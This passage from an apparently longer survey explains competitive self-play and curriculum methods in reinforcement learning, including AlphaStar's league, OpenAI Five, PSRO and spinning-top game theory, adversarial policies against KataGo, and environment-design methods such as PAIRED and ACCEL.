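AlphaStar played anonymously on Battle.net, the game's online service, which matches people with opponents of similar rating. It could take at most 22 actions in any five seconds and had to move a camera around the map as people do. Its final ratings were 6,275 as Protoss, 6,048 as Terran and 5,835 as Zerg. It rated above 99.8 per cent of ranked players and reached Grandmaster, the highest division, with all three races.

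The final ratings rest mainly on 30 games per race, and AlphaStar's opponents did not know whom they were playing. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that the games don't measure how easily someone could exploit AlphaStar over repeated matches. This gap matters because practice let the two testers beat the Capture the Flag agents. Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, a professional who had lost five games to an earlier, less restricted AlphaStar, said he could still see some weaknesses in the final version.

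### What the league added, and what the human games added

To find out which parts mattered, Vinyals and colleagues ran shorter experiments with only Protoss players on one map. They rated the resulting agents against a fixed set of test opponents.

| What they varied | Version | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Opponents | All past versions equally | 1,143 |
| | Past versions, favouring hard ones | 1,273 |
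| | Latest version only | 1,519 |
| | Half latest version, half hard past versions | 1,540 |
| League | Main agents only | 1,540 |
| | With main exploiters | 1,693 |
| | With both kinds of exploiter | 1,824 |
| Human games | None | 149 |
| | Imitation as a starting point only | 1,020 |
| | With the penalty for departing from imitation | 1,400 |
| | With human strategies to follow as well | 1,540 |

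Fictitious self-play did worst of the four ways to choose opponents, although it has the best theoretical guarantee. Plain self-play was almost as strong as the best mixture, but it forgot much more. Its win rate against the past version it found hardest to beat, averaged over training, was 46 per cent, compared with 71 per cent for the mixture. Playing the latest version seems to make agents improve quickly, and playing past versions helps them keep what they have learned.

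Both kinds of exploiter helped, together adding 284 points. On this scale, a lead of d points corresponds to a win rate of 1 / (1 + e^(−d/400)), so an agent trained with both would win about 67 per cent of games against one trained without them. The test may slightly overstate the benefit, because the test opponents included 20 early league exploiters from the full training run, and agents trained with exploiters had already practised against similar opponents.

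Human games made a far larger difference. An agent trained without them was rated 149, below the 418 of StarCraft's own "very easy" computer player. The league improved agents that already knew how to play StarCraft, but this agent learned very little from competition alone. These runs were short, and more training might have narrowed the gap.

### OpenAI Five mostly played itself

Dota 2 is a game between two teams of five players, who each control one "hero". A team wins by destroying the Ancient, a large building in the other team's base. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI Five learned to play without imitating human games, using the same reinforcement learning method and training system as the hide-and-seek agents. But it could use only 17 of the 117 heroes, and scripts handled some decisions, such as which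 items to buy.

OpenAI Five had no exploiters. It played its latest version in 80 per cent of training games and past versions in the other 20 per cent. Each past version i had a score q_i, and its chance of selection p_i was proportional to e^(q_i). Whenever the current agent beat it, its score fell:

q_i ← q_i − 0.01 / (N p_i)

Here N is the number of past versions. If the past version won, its score stayed the same. Dividing by p_i makes a rarely chosen version lose more points per defeat, which offsets its playing less often, so on average its score falls at a rate that depends only on how often it loses when it plays. Old versions that could still win stayed in use, as in AlphaStar's league, but they made up a much smaller part of training than they did there.

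Designers did more of the teaching through rewards. Winning gave each hero 5 points, dying subtracted 1, and each unit of gold added 0.006, so 1,000 gold was initially worth 6 points, more than winning. All rewards except the one for winning shrank by 40 per cent every ten minutes, so after half an hour 1,000 gold was worth about 1.3 points. The system also deducted the opposing team's average reward to keep the game zero-sum.

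A setting called team spirit, τ, controlled how much heroes shared:

r_i = (1 − τ)ρ_i + τρ̄

Here ρ_i is the reward hero i earned, ρ̄ is the team average and r_i is the reward the hero received. If one hero earned 10 points and the others none, a team spirit of τ = 0.3 would give that hero 7.6 points and each teammate 0.6. OpenAI started with a low τ, which made it easier for each agent to learn which of its own actions had led to reward, and raised τ towards 1 as the team improved.

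In a small experiment, Berner and colleagues trained agents through self-play with rewards only for winning or losing, instead of more detailed rewards. The agents learned much more slowly and were weaker early in the game, but they still learned to beat OpenAI's scripted player consistently.

OpenAI also randomised the training games. Heroes started with different amounts of gold, health and speed, and the health of Roshan, a powerful monster that early agents could not kill at full strength, varied too. Agents that met only the full-strength Roshan would learn to avoid it and might never try again. Meeting a weakened Roshan let them discover that killing it was worthwhile. This part of the curriculum came from the designers, not from competition.

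OpenAI Five's most striking difference from earlier work was its scale. According to OpenAI (2019), it played the equivalent of about 45,000 years of Dota in ten months. Its developers had expected to need more sophisticated algorithms and were surprised that they mainly needed more training. They later trained a second agent from scratch on the final version of the game, using about a fifth of the computation. It beat OpenAI Five in over 98 per cent of games and was still improving when they stopped training it.

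### The world champions and the public

OpenAI Five lost twice to professional teams at The International, Dota's main championship, in August 2018. The Wire's *Dota Redux* noted that its heroes seemed reluctant to split up, although the map is large and holding an advantage requires spreading out. After eight times as much training, OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning champions, by two games to none in April 2019. The Register (2019) reported that OG were slightly ahead in kills after 18 minutes of the first game, and their player Johan "N0tail" Sundstein said, "I thought we had game one for sure." However, OG were no longer the strongest team, and Irpan (2019) pointed out that one ranking had them eleventh at the time.

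Later that month, anyone could play against OpenAI Five for four days. It won 7,215 of 7,257 games, or 99.4 per cent. Those wins include 3,140 games that people abandoned; without them, the figure is 99.0 per cent. It took 459 games for a human team to win, according to GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches*.

One team then won ten games in a row, and ONE Esports' *OpenAI's bots trounced humans 7215 to 42 in Dota 2* explains how. The players avoided large fights, which OpenAI Five was good at, and attacked along separate paths instead. They killed creeps, small computer-controlled soldiers, before these reached their base, to help protect their buildings. They also used invisibility to attack buildings and escape, and bought items that let them destroy the Ancient quickly while OpenAI Five failed to defend it.

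Greg Brockman of OpenAI said that more training could not fix weaknesses in the scripted parts, but that the agents could learn to deal with invisibility. He also stressed that nobody had found the kind of easy exploit that defeats ordinary game bots. That is fair, since only 29 of 3,193 teams won a game. But the ten-game streak shows that a system can beat the champions and still have a weakness that its copies never exploited.

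A human player had already done an exploiter's job for OpenAI by exposing a weakness in an earlier agent. *More on Dota 2* (2017) describes how this agent, which played one-against-one games, lost to the professional Pajkatt when he bought a magic wand unusually early. OpenAI added his choice of items to the training games. Two days later, a new version began baiting its opponents into attacking by taking a lot of damage at the start of each game, which at first looked like a fault. With further self-play, the agents learned to counter the bait. They learned both tactics through competition, but a person had to introduce the early wand.

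### Did exploiters invent anything?

AlphaStar's league is a borderline case of an autocurriculum, in which no designer sets the sequence of challenges. DeepMind decided who played whom and when to reset exploiters. But nobody told a main exploiter which weakness to look for or a main agent how to respond, and each response changed which weaknesses the next exploiter could use. Much of what the agents learned also came from human games.

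There is good evidence that exploiters helped the main agents fix weaknesses in their play. Main exploiters did worse as training continued, apparently because the main agents became harder to exploit. Main agents also got better at beating 17 players outside the league, each trained to follow a particular human strategy. Newer main agents consistently beat older ones. Vinyals and colleagues counted about 3 million rock-paper-scissors cycles that included at least one exploiter, but only about 200 among main agents alone. Exploiters outnumbered main agents, which explains some of this 15,000-fold difference but probably not all of it.

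The evidence for new strategies is weaker. Exploiters quickly tried different mixes of units, and the main agents' armies changed too, but people may already have used those armies. The professional player Diego "Kelazhur" Schwimer called AlphaStar's play "unimaginably unusual", but this is an expert's impression, not a measurement. Searching the 971,000 human games for the final exploiters' strategies would be a better test. Until somebody does that, the safest reading is that exploiters mainly made the main agents practise against strategies they would otherwise have neglected.

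Comparing AlphaStar with OpenAI Five can't settle whether enough training makes exploiters unnecessary, because the two projects also differed in the game, the rewards and the use of human data. Within StarCraft, the closest thing to OpenAI's method is training AlphaStar's main agents without exploiters, and those agents were clearly weaker than the ones trained in the full league. Nobody has reported the opposite experiment, in which OpenAI Five trains with exploiters. OpenAI Five lost to invisible heroes and scattered attacks, and an exploiter might have found such weaknesses first.

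### What later systems kept

Later systems have mostly borrowed parts of the league instead of the whole design. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) describes two such systems. One, MAESTRO, keeps a population of opponents but chooses each opponent together with a racetrack or arena, because the opponent that is hardest on average may not be the hardest on a particular track. It looks for pairs with high regret, meaning a large gap between the learner's score and the best attainable score.

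The other, MADRID, looks for an agent's weaknesses as an exploiter does, but after training is over. It searches for situations in which TiZero, a strong agent for simulated football, plays badly compared with other policies. The search divides the pitch into 160 areas and keeps the worst cases for each, including some in which TiZero is caught offside. It therefore finds many different weaknesses, whereas a main exploiter needs only one it can use to win. TiZero doesn't learn from the search, so fixing these weaknesses would take further training on the results.

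The X-Box boxing robots also used a population of opponents, but the Gigaflow driving system did not. Exploiters are less obviously useful in driving, because a driver that has learned to make other cars crash would be a poor model of ordinary traffic.

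## Why competition goes in circles, and when populations prevent it

Most competitive games, like StarCraft, involve both differences in overall skill and cycles of strategies that beat one another. The balance between the two affects whether plain self-play works and how many past opponents a learner needs to keep.

### Separating skill from cycles

Balduzzi and colleagues proved that any two-player zero-sum game in which both sides have the same options is the sum of a purely transitive game and a purely cyclic one. For example, suppose there are no draws, and A wins 80 per cent of its games against B, B wins 70 per cent against C, and C wins 60 per cent against A. Measured as the share of games won minus the share lost, A beats B by 0.6, B beats C by 0.4 and C beats A by 0.2.

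A player's rating is its average result, counting a zero against itself:

- A: (0 + 0.6 − 0.2) / 3 = 0.133
- B: (−0.6 + 0 + 0.4) / 3 = −0.067
- C: (0.2 − 0.4 + 0) / 3 = −0.067

Subtracting the difference in ratings from each result leaves the cyclic part.

| Match | Result | Difference in ratings | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| B against C | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| C against A | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.4 |

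The remainder is a pure cycle of size 0.4, in which each player gains 0.4 from one opponent and loses 0.4 to the other. The cycle is larger here than any difference in skill. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) applies the same split to preferences about language models' answers and proves that the split is unique if the cyclic part must average zero for every player.

Balduzzi and colleagues also measure results by the logarithm of the odds of winning. On that scale, a game has no cyclic part if Elo ratings predict its win probabilities exactly.

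The ratings depend on who else is in the pool. If an identical copy of C joins, the averages over four players become 0.05 for A and B and −0.05 for each C. A is no longer rated above B, although no player's strategy has changed.

A Nash equilibrium avoids this problem. For the original three players, it uses A one third of the time, B one sixth and C one half, and adding a copy of C would only split C's half between the two copies. C has the largest share despite its low rating because it beats A only narrowly, so it must be played often to cancel A's large advantage over B.

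### Which opponents to train against

A learner that always answers the latest version goes round this game in the order A, C, B, A. Fictitious play answers the average of all past versions instead. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which Lanctot and colleagues introduced in 2017, choose the mixture of opponents more carefully:

1. Play all the policies in the population against one another and record the results in a table.
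2. Calculate a Nash equilibrium of the table.
3. Train a new policy to beat that mixture. The "oracle" is whatever training method does this.
4. Add the new policy to the population, and repeat until no new policy gains anything.

The method starts with A and adds C, which beats A. The equilibrium of these two is C alone, so the method next adds B, which beats C. With all three in the population, the equilibrium is the mixture above. No player can gain against it, so training stops after two additions. A looked obsolete when C was its only opponent but became useful again once B was added, which is why it is risky to discard policies that lose.

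In a large game, the new policy comes from reinforcement learning and is only approximately the best response. Filling in the table also takes a lot of computation, since a population of 900, about the size of AlphaStar's league, has more than 400,000 pairings.

PSRO can also stop too early. Balduzzi and colleagues describe a game that has both feeble and decisive versions of rock, paper and scissors. An equal mixture of the feeble versions already breaks even against every strategy, so PSRO stops without finding the decisive ones, which would win by much more against an opponent that plays badly. They therefore proposed training each policy in the equilibrium only against opponents that it already beats or ties. Paper then learns to beat rock more decisively. Training rock against paper, which beats it, would make rock more like scissors and the population less varied.

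The researchers tested the methods on Colonel Blotto, a game in which each player divides ten coins among three areas and tries to outbid the other in most of them. With equal amounts of training, the modified PSRO did best, ordinary PSRO and fictitious play did about equally well, and the last agent from self-play did worst. When the researchers kept every agent that self-play had produced, self-play slightly outperformed ordinary PSRO and fictitious play, but in a second game it came last even with every agent kept. Some of the benefit of a population may therefore come just from keeping old policies, however the learner chooses among them.

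### Games shaped like spinning tops

If a game has too many cycles, no practical population can cover them all. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, proposed that the games people enjoy are easier to cover. They pictured such a game as a spinning top, where height represents skill and width represents how many strategies at that level beat one another in cycles. The top is widest in the middle because there are many ways to be mediocre but few ways to lose to everyone or play superbly.

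The simplest version of the idea divides all the strategies in a game into layers. Every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy in the layers below, so cycles occur only within a layer. From the top down, the layers grow or stay the same size until the largest one, then shrink or stay the same size.

Suppose a learner keeps a fixed number of strategies and repeatedly replaces one of them with a new strategy that beats them all. Czarnecki and colleagues proved that this process converges if the strongest member of the population is already above the widest layer and the population is at least as large as that member's layer. If every member is below the widest layer, the population must be as large as the widest layer.

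If rock, paper and scissors form one layer and a fourth strategy above them beats all three, a learner that remembers only its last opponent can cycle through the three forever. A learner that remembers all three can beat them all at once only with the fourth. The proof applies to any training method that keeps finding strategies that beat the whole population, though finding them may be the hard part.

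The result is hard to use directly, because finding the size of the widest layer requires examining the entire game. Real games also don't divide so neatly into layers. Czarnecki and colleagues therefore used a looser grouping, in which the strategies in the game's Nash equilibrium form the top cluster, the equilibrium of the remaining strategies forms the next, and so on. They proved that if a population contains a whole cluster, any strategy that beats the entire population belongs to a higher cluster.

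### A cycle of 2 to the 1000 in Go

Czarnecki and colleagues also proved that Go has a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies, a number with more than 300 digits. The proof uses players that send each other coded messages:

1. Each player places stones only on its own half of the board, which has 180 points. The order in which it fills them can encode about 1,000 bits, enough to identify any one of 2^1000 strategies.
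2. Each player reads the other's number and looks up the pair in a table that both know in advance.
3. The player that the table lists as the loser loses on purpose, for instance by resigning.

The table can contain any set of results, including one enormous cycle. The same argument gives at least 36,000 bits for ten minutes of StarCraft or Dota, but only about 5.6 bits for noughts and crosses, enough for 47 strategies.

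Czarnecki and colleagues acknowledge that no sensible person plays Go like this. The proof shows that the middle of the game is extremely wide. The narrow top remains a hypothesis, and the evidence for it comes from experiments.

### Nine games and Xiangqi

The researchers collected about a thousand players for each of eight small board games, including Connect Four, noughts and crosses, and Go on 3×3 and 4×4 boards. The players were search programs that looked different numbers of moves ahead, and some of them tried to lose. The ninth data set came from AlphaStar's league. In all nine, the clusters were largest at intermediate skill.

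They then simulated learning by repeatedly replacing the oldest member of a population with the weakest available player that beat the population on average. Small populations went in circles. Populations above a critical size, which differed between games, reached the best players in almost every experiment.

This evidence reasonably supports the hypothesis in small games, but the samples partly shaped the result. Including programs that tried to lose helped produce the narrow bottom. AlphaStar's league trained new agents to beat old ones, so, as Czarnecki and colleagues point out, the results from these agents may describe the league better than StarCraft itself.

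Some games have a different shape, such as Colonel Blotto, where the clusters kept growing as skill increased. A three-card version of poker looked similar. Both games mainly interest game theorists.

A later study, *JiangJun* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2023), analysed more than 10,000 online games of Xiangqi, or Chinese chess, played by people. It again found a spinning top, with cycles among players of middling rating, and it also found cycles among saved versions of a program trained by self-play. Most research on cycles has concerned games with hidden information, whereas both Xiangqi players can see the whole board. The human games extend the evidence to a full-sized game, though only over the range of skill that people reach.

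### Fewer new strategies near the top

If the hypothesis is right, a population can be smaller once its members are good. Czarnecki and colleagues suggest that this explains some differences between well-known systems. A program that starts with human examples or looks many moves ahead begins at a higher skill level, where there are fewer cycles, so it may succeed with a simpler way of choosing opponents.

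Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues argued that the same narrowing limits an autocurriculum, because improving players pose fewer new problems for one another. The players may keep getting better, but increasingly by playing similar strategies more accurately.

Colonel Blotto shows that novelty doesn't shrink in every competitive game. However, much of the game's growing variety consists of rearrangements. Putting most of the coins in the first area and putting most of them in the last are different strategies, and a good player has to mix them, but a player who has learned one needs hardly any new skill to learn the other.

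How soon this limit matters depends on how close today's agents are to the top. Some win often enough against people to seem very close, but their losses to opponents designed to exploit them suggest that they are further away.

### The blocker that never stood up

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) trained new opponents to beat the simulated wrestlers, runners and footballers that Bansal and colleagues had trained. These opponents were exploiters, like those in AlphaStar's league, but their targets were no longer learning. The exploiters trained for 20 million steps, less than 3 per cent of what their targets had needed.

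In You Shall Not Pass, the exploiter won 86 per cent of its games as the blocker, compared with 47 per cent for a normal blocker. It lay contorted on the floor and never stood up, yet the runner fell over without being touched.

To find out why, the researchers hid the blocker's position from the runner. The runner then won 99 per cent of its games against the exploiter. Hiding a normal blocker's position had the opposite effect, raising the blocker's win rate from 47 to 78 per cent. So the exploiter won by affecting what the runner saw, not by physically blocking it. Strange behaviour alone wasn't enough, since blockers that moved at random or not at all won less than 1 per cent of the time.

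The results in sumo were mixed. One exploiter learned to kneel in the middle of the ring, and its target fell over while trying to tackle it in 88 per cent of bouts. Against two other wrestlers, kneeling won only 62 and 45 per cent of bouts, less than normal opponents won. Gleave and colleagues had also changed the rules so that a wrestler lost if it fell before its opponent touched it, which Bansal and colleagues had counted as a draw. Four-legged ants were much harder to exploit than humanoids, perhaps because each ant observes fewer numbers that its opponent controls or because ants are harder to topple.

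Retraining the runner against the exploiter cut the exploiter's win rate from 87 to about 10 per cent, but the runner lost its ability to handle a normal blocker. Training against both kinds of opponent largely prevented this. New exploiters then beat the retrained runners at least as often as before, by lying down and tripping them. These exploiters had to touch the runner to win, which is a small sign of progress. *Imitating Opponent to Win* (2022) reports that retraining against stronger exploiters made agents substantially more resilient, including to exploiters trained with other methods.

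### A ring of stones

The wrestlers were clumsy by human standards, so their weaknesses might have come only from poor training. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tested a similar attack on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which learns by self-play.

The first exploiter won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo when KataGo played without search, choosing moves without looking ahead. It tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the exploiter was ahead under the computer scoring rules. Winning this way was close to a technicality, and a simple rule about when to pass stopped the attack completely.

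The second exploiter found a real weakness. It lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at more than 99 per cent until shortly before the capture, often until the move before. Searching further ahead helped only a little. The table shows the exploiter's win rate as KataGo's search increased, measured in "visits", roughly the number of positions it considers per move.

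| KataGo's visits per move | Exploiter's win rate |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 4,096 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 82% |
| 10 million | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo with 4,096 visits per move is already much stronger than the best human players. At 10 million visits, each move takes more than an hour on a good home computer. Training the exploiter took about 14 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo.

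The exploiter beats KataGo, and KataGo beats amateurs, but the exploiter plays Go so badly that amateurs beat it. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned its strategy from the game records and used it to win more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo program online. The researcher even won after giving the program a nine-stone head start.

Wang and colleagues present this cycle as evidence against the idea that Go becomes more transitive as skill rises. It rules out neat layers unless KataGo, the exploiter and the amateurs all belong to the same layer, which would then be very large. The spinning top could still be right if KataGo is much further from perfect play than its results against people suggest. Either way, beating every human is poor evidence that a program has reached the narrow part of the spinning top. The study of nine games could not have found such a cycle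 in full-sized Go, because it used tiny boards and included no player trained to exploit another.

### Three attempts to repair KataGo

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting 0.08 per cent of its training games from positions in which a ring was forming. By May 2023, the original exploiter won none of 50 games against a new version that used just 32 visits per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the exploiter more, and it won 47 per cent of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, still by capturing rings.

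Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence on later versions and tried two more. In one, KataGo and an exploiter took turns training against each other for nine rounds. In the other, the researchers trained a new Go program with a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from KataGo's type of neural network. They then trained new exploiters against each defence.

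| Defence | Exploiter's method | Visits | Exploiter's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training from ring positions, December 2023 | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Training from ring positions, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Training from ring positions, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds, exploiter from the last round | Ring | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds, newly trained exploiter | Ring | 512 | 81% |
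| Different network | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

*Beyond the Board* (2024) describes a new kind of mistake, the "gift", in which KataGo needlessly gave away two stones, expecting to recapture. A rule against repeating an earlier position prevented the recapture, and the exploiter saved a doomed group.

The defences made attacks harder. The newly trained exploiter in the table won only 4 per cent of games when the defender used 4,096 visits. But in the version published in April 2025, Tseng and colleagues still concluded that none of the defences could withstand an attacker that adapts.

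The nine rounds are a small autocurriculum, and they produced little that was new. Both sides could generally beat opponents from all the earlier rounds, so they were not going in circles as in rock-paper-scissors, and this would count as progress by Cliff and Miller's test for pursuers and evaders. But every exploiter won by capturing a ring, and only details such as the ring's size, its position and the stones inside it changed. People see these variations as the same trick and can defend against all of them about equally easily. KataGo had to learn each one almost separately and never learned the general idea.

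Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the weakness, because a program whose only opponent shares its blind spots is unlikely to explore positions that would expose them. Their evidence is mainly that changing the network didn't help, and they acknowledge that the cause could instead be deep learning in general. They suggest trying PSRO, which might find the ring attack during training and remove the weakness.

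There is some evidence from xiangqi that populations help. Li and colleagues combined PSRO with the kind of search that Go programs use, and an opponent trained to exploit the resulting program won 8.4 per cent of games, compared with 25.5 per cent against a program trained by ordinary self-play. But the lower figure may only mean that this opponent missed a weakness. Go players had been using KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited its weakness with rings before they trained an opponent to look for weaknesses.

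## Teachers that build environments for a learner

In Go, StarCraft and hide-and-seek, people define what counts as winning, and the agents play against each other. An agent can also compete against a learner by choosing the learner's task, and it can keep changing that task. Like an opposing player, it gains when the learner does badly.

### Alice goes first

In Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues (2017), *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play*, two policies called Alice and Bob take turns controlling one simulated body. Alice moves around, perhaps opening a door or switching off a light, and then stops. Bob takes over and has to undo what Alice did. In another version, the program resets the world and Bob has to repeat it. The rewards are

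Bob: −γ t_B

Alice: γ max(0, t_B − t_A)

where t_A and t_B are the steps each one takes and γ sets the scale. If Bob fails, t_B counts as all the time Alice left. Suppose that γ = 1 and the limit is 80 steps. If Alice takes 10 steps and Bob takes 25, Alice gets 15. If Bob fails, t_B is 70 and Alice gets 60. But if Alice spends 30 steps on a task and Bob fails, Alice gets only 20. Alice therefore does best by finding the shortest task that Bob can't do.

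Sukhbaatar and colleagues argue that in small, predictable worlds, Bob can get from any state to any other in the fewest possible steps at equilibrium. If Bob were slow at some task, Alice could increase her reward by setting it. At equilibrium, Alice's reward is always zero, so the curriculum ends.

In a corridor with 25 positions, an Alice that moved at random helped Bob at first but later held it back, because random movement rarely goes far. When Alice learned instead, it kept setting longer trips, and Bob did about as well as an agent given a bonus for visiting unfamiliar positions.

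At OpenAI, Plappert, Sampedro and colleagues (2021) applied asymmetric self-play to a simulated robot arm in *Asymmetric self-play for automatic goal discovery in robotic manipulation*. One agent, Alice, rearranges objects on a table, and another, Bob, has to produce the same arrangement from the same starting point. Alice gets 1 point for setting a valid goal and 5 more if Bob fails.

The researchers tested Bob on pushing, turning over, lifting and stacking blocks. Bob could do all four without having trained on them. Policies that trained directly on these tasks made no progress, and even with hand-designed curricula they never learned to lift or stack blocks. In a larger version with up to ten objects of varied shapes, Bob could also handle many unfamiliar objects and goals, such as setting a table. It had trouble with rolling balls and with stacks of more than three blocks.

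Bob's skill at moving objects transferred much better than the hide-and-seek agents' did, probably because Bob had practised with many goals. The new tasks also had the same form as the old ones, since Bob always had to match a given arrangement.

Competition alone was not enough, though. Unlike a rival in an ordinary game, Alice also demonstrated the solution. Whenever Bob failed, it learned by imitating that solution, and without this imitation it failed all the block tests.

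### Why a hostile generator fails

Alice can set only tasks it has just done. A generator that builds the world has no such restriction. If it is rewarded when the learner fails, its simplest strategy is to make success impossible, for example by walling off the goal in a maze. The learner then gets no reward whatever it does, which is another case of disengagement.

In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) trained a simulated hopping robot against an opponent that applied twisting forces to its joints. They limited the opponent's strength at first and raised the limit over 300 rounds of training. At full strength, the opponent drove the robot's reward to zero and kept it there.

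Placing obstacles at random avoids this problem, but scattered blocks rarely form corridors, so a learner gets little practice with anything like a real maze.

Dennis and colleagues' method, PAIRED, trains three networks. A generator places the walls, the goal and the starting point. The protagonist is the agent the researchers want to train, and the antagonist is a second agent that attempts the same maze. The generator's reward is an estimate of regret, the gap between the best attainable score and the learner's score:

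regret ≈ antagonist's return − protagonist's return

Suppose the generator can choose among three mazes.

| Maze | Antagonist's return | Protagonist's return | Estimated regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open room | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Sealed room | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hard maze | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

A generator that only minimized the protagonist's score would choose the sealed room, but PAIRED's generator maximizes regret, so it chooses the hard maze. If the protagonist improves there to 0.7, the regret falls to 0.1 and the generator has to find another environment. When faster solutions earn more, the antagonist scores highest on easy mazes, so the generator gains most from the easiest maze that only the antagonist can solve.

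In practice, each agent makes several attempts, and the program estimates regret by subtracting the protagonist's average result from the antagonist's best. This was meant to reduce noise, but it also favours mazes with inconsistent results. For example, if each agent makes four attempts at a maze that it solves half the time, and a success is worth 1, the estimated regret averages about 0.44 although neither agent is better.

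### What the equilibrium guarantees

Dennis and colleagues proved that at a certain kind of Nash equilibrium, the protagonist follows a minimax regret policy, which makes its largest regret over all the environments the generator could build as small as possible. If the gap between the rewards for success and failure is large enough, and some policy succeeds wherever success is possible, then a minimax regret policy will too.

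These strong guarantees depend on strong assumptions. The generator and antagonist must jointly be a best response to the protagonist, so that they could not gain even by changing together. Otherwise, the protagonist and antagonist might both be unable to solve some maze, and the measured regret there would be zero. At an ordinary equilibrium, the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist everywhere, but this is a weak guarantee if the antagonist performs poorly. Training is not guaranteed to reach either kind of equilibrium.

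PAIRED's agents still had some success on two difficult mazes designed by people, solving Labyrinth in 40 per cent of attempts and Maze in 18 per cent. Agents trained with a hostile generator solved them in 10 and 0 per cent of attempts, and agents trained on random mazes never solved either. Each figure comes from 50 attempts, so 18 per cent is only nine successes. PAIRED's generator had no examples of human mazes and no reward for building corridors.

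### Keeping and editing good levels

Training a generator turned out to be unnecessary in many cases. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, improved a method called Prioritized Level Replay (PLR), which generates levels at random and keeps the useful ones. A level is one particular environment, such as a single maze. ACCEL, which Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design*, adds a fourth step:

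1. The program generates a random level, and the learner plays it without learning from it.
2. The program estimates the learner's regret and stores the level if the estimate is high.
3. At other times, the learner trains on stored levels, mostly those with high estimates.
4. In ACCEL, the program also makes a few random changes to levels the learner has practised on, then tests the results in the same way.

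Neither method needs an antagonist. They can estimate regret by taking the learner's best score so far on a level and subtracting the score its value function predicts. If the best score is 0.9 and the prediction is 0.3, the estimate is 0.6. Another estimate, called positive value loss, averages how far results exceeded the prediction, ignoring the times they fell short.

PLR's agents needed fewer than 250 million steps to outperform agents that PAIRED trained for 3 billion. Jiang and colleagues suggest that random search adapts faster because a generator that learns by trial and error lags behind the student. In a car-racing game, PAIRED's generator also found simple tracks that happened to suit the antagonist. The tracks became easier over time, and the protagonist eventually drove badly even on simple ones.

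On mazes of 51 by 51 squares, far larger than those in training, ACCEL's agents succeeded 53 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for PLR's. On obstacle courses for a simulated two-legged walker, they scored almost three times as much as PLR's agents. Editing levels helped, but for the walker, starting with easy ones mattered more.

Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues (2023) showed in *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* that a trained generator can perform roughly as well as the replay methods. They improved PAIRED to that level by encouraging more varied behaviour and letting one student imitate the other.

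### Environments with their own agents

The walker's courses came from *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, an earlier and more ambitious project by Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019). They wanted a process that could keep inventing problems and solving them, as evolution does. POET keeps a population of environments, each with its own agent. *Co-optimising Robot Morphology and Controller in a Simulated Open-Ended Environment* (2021) describes three main steps: POET makes altered copies of environments whose agents do well enough, trains each agent in its own environment, and regularly tests every agent in every environment. If an agent from another environment does better than the current one, a copy of it replaces the current one.

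These transfers were essential because an agent sometimes needed a skill from a course that didn't seem to lead toward the one it was trying to solve. Agents failed to solve many of POET's hard courses when they trained only on those courses, or when they followed a series of courses leading directly to them.

ACCEL reached courses about as difficult as POET's with less than half a per cent of the simulated steps. It trains one agent for all courses, while POET trains a specialist for each. Parker-Holder and colleagues tested ACCEL's agents on six kinds of course that POET had solved. In nine of ten training runs, the agent completed at least one of the six at least once in 100 attempts. This task was harder than POET's own because the details of each course varied between attempts, but POET's specialists probably had some skills that ACCEL's agents lacked.

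### Do the estimates measure regret?

PLR and ACCEL depend on regret estimates, and Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues found in *No Regrets* (2024) that the common ones are poor. They compared the estimates with the learner's success rate on 2,500 levels of a robot navigation task, ranging from levels it never solved to levels it always solved. The estimate based on the best past score rose slightly with the success rate, so it tended to favour levels the learner had already mastered. Positive value loss did a little better, but it was so noisy that it also selected many solved levels. The researchers suspect that a robot with a limited view can't predict its own score well enough for either estimate to work.

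"No Regrets" (Rutherford et al., 2024) proposes a simpler measure called learnability, p(1 − p), where p is the learner's success rate. Learnability is highest for levels that the learner solves half the time and 0 for those it always or never solves. AlphaStar's league used the same formula to find evenly matched opponents. Agents trained on levels with high learnability were more reliable on their worst levels than agents trained with PLR or ACCEL.

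This doesn't refute the theory behind regret. When Rutherford and colleagues used only solvable levels, they could measure regret as 1 − p, and training on it worked as well as training on learnability. When they allowed unsolvable levels, the same formula performed badly because it favors impossible levels, as the hostile generator does.

Learnability is 0 both for an impossible level and for one that is slightly too hard. PAIRED can sometimes distinguish the two by using its antagonist. Learnability also applies only to tasks with a clear success or failure, and estimating the success rate p takes many extra attempts.

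### Robots on rough ground

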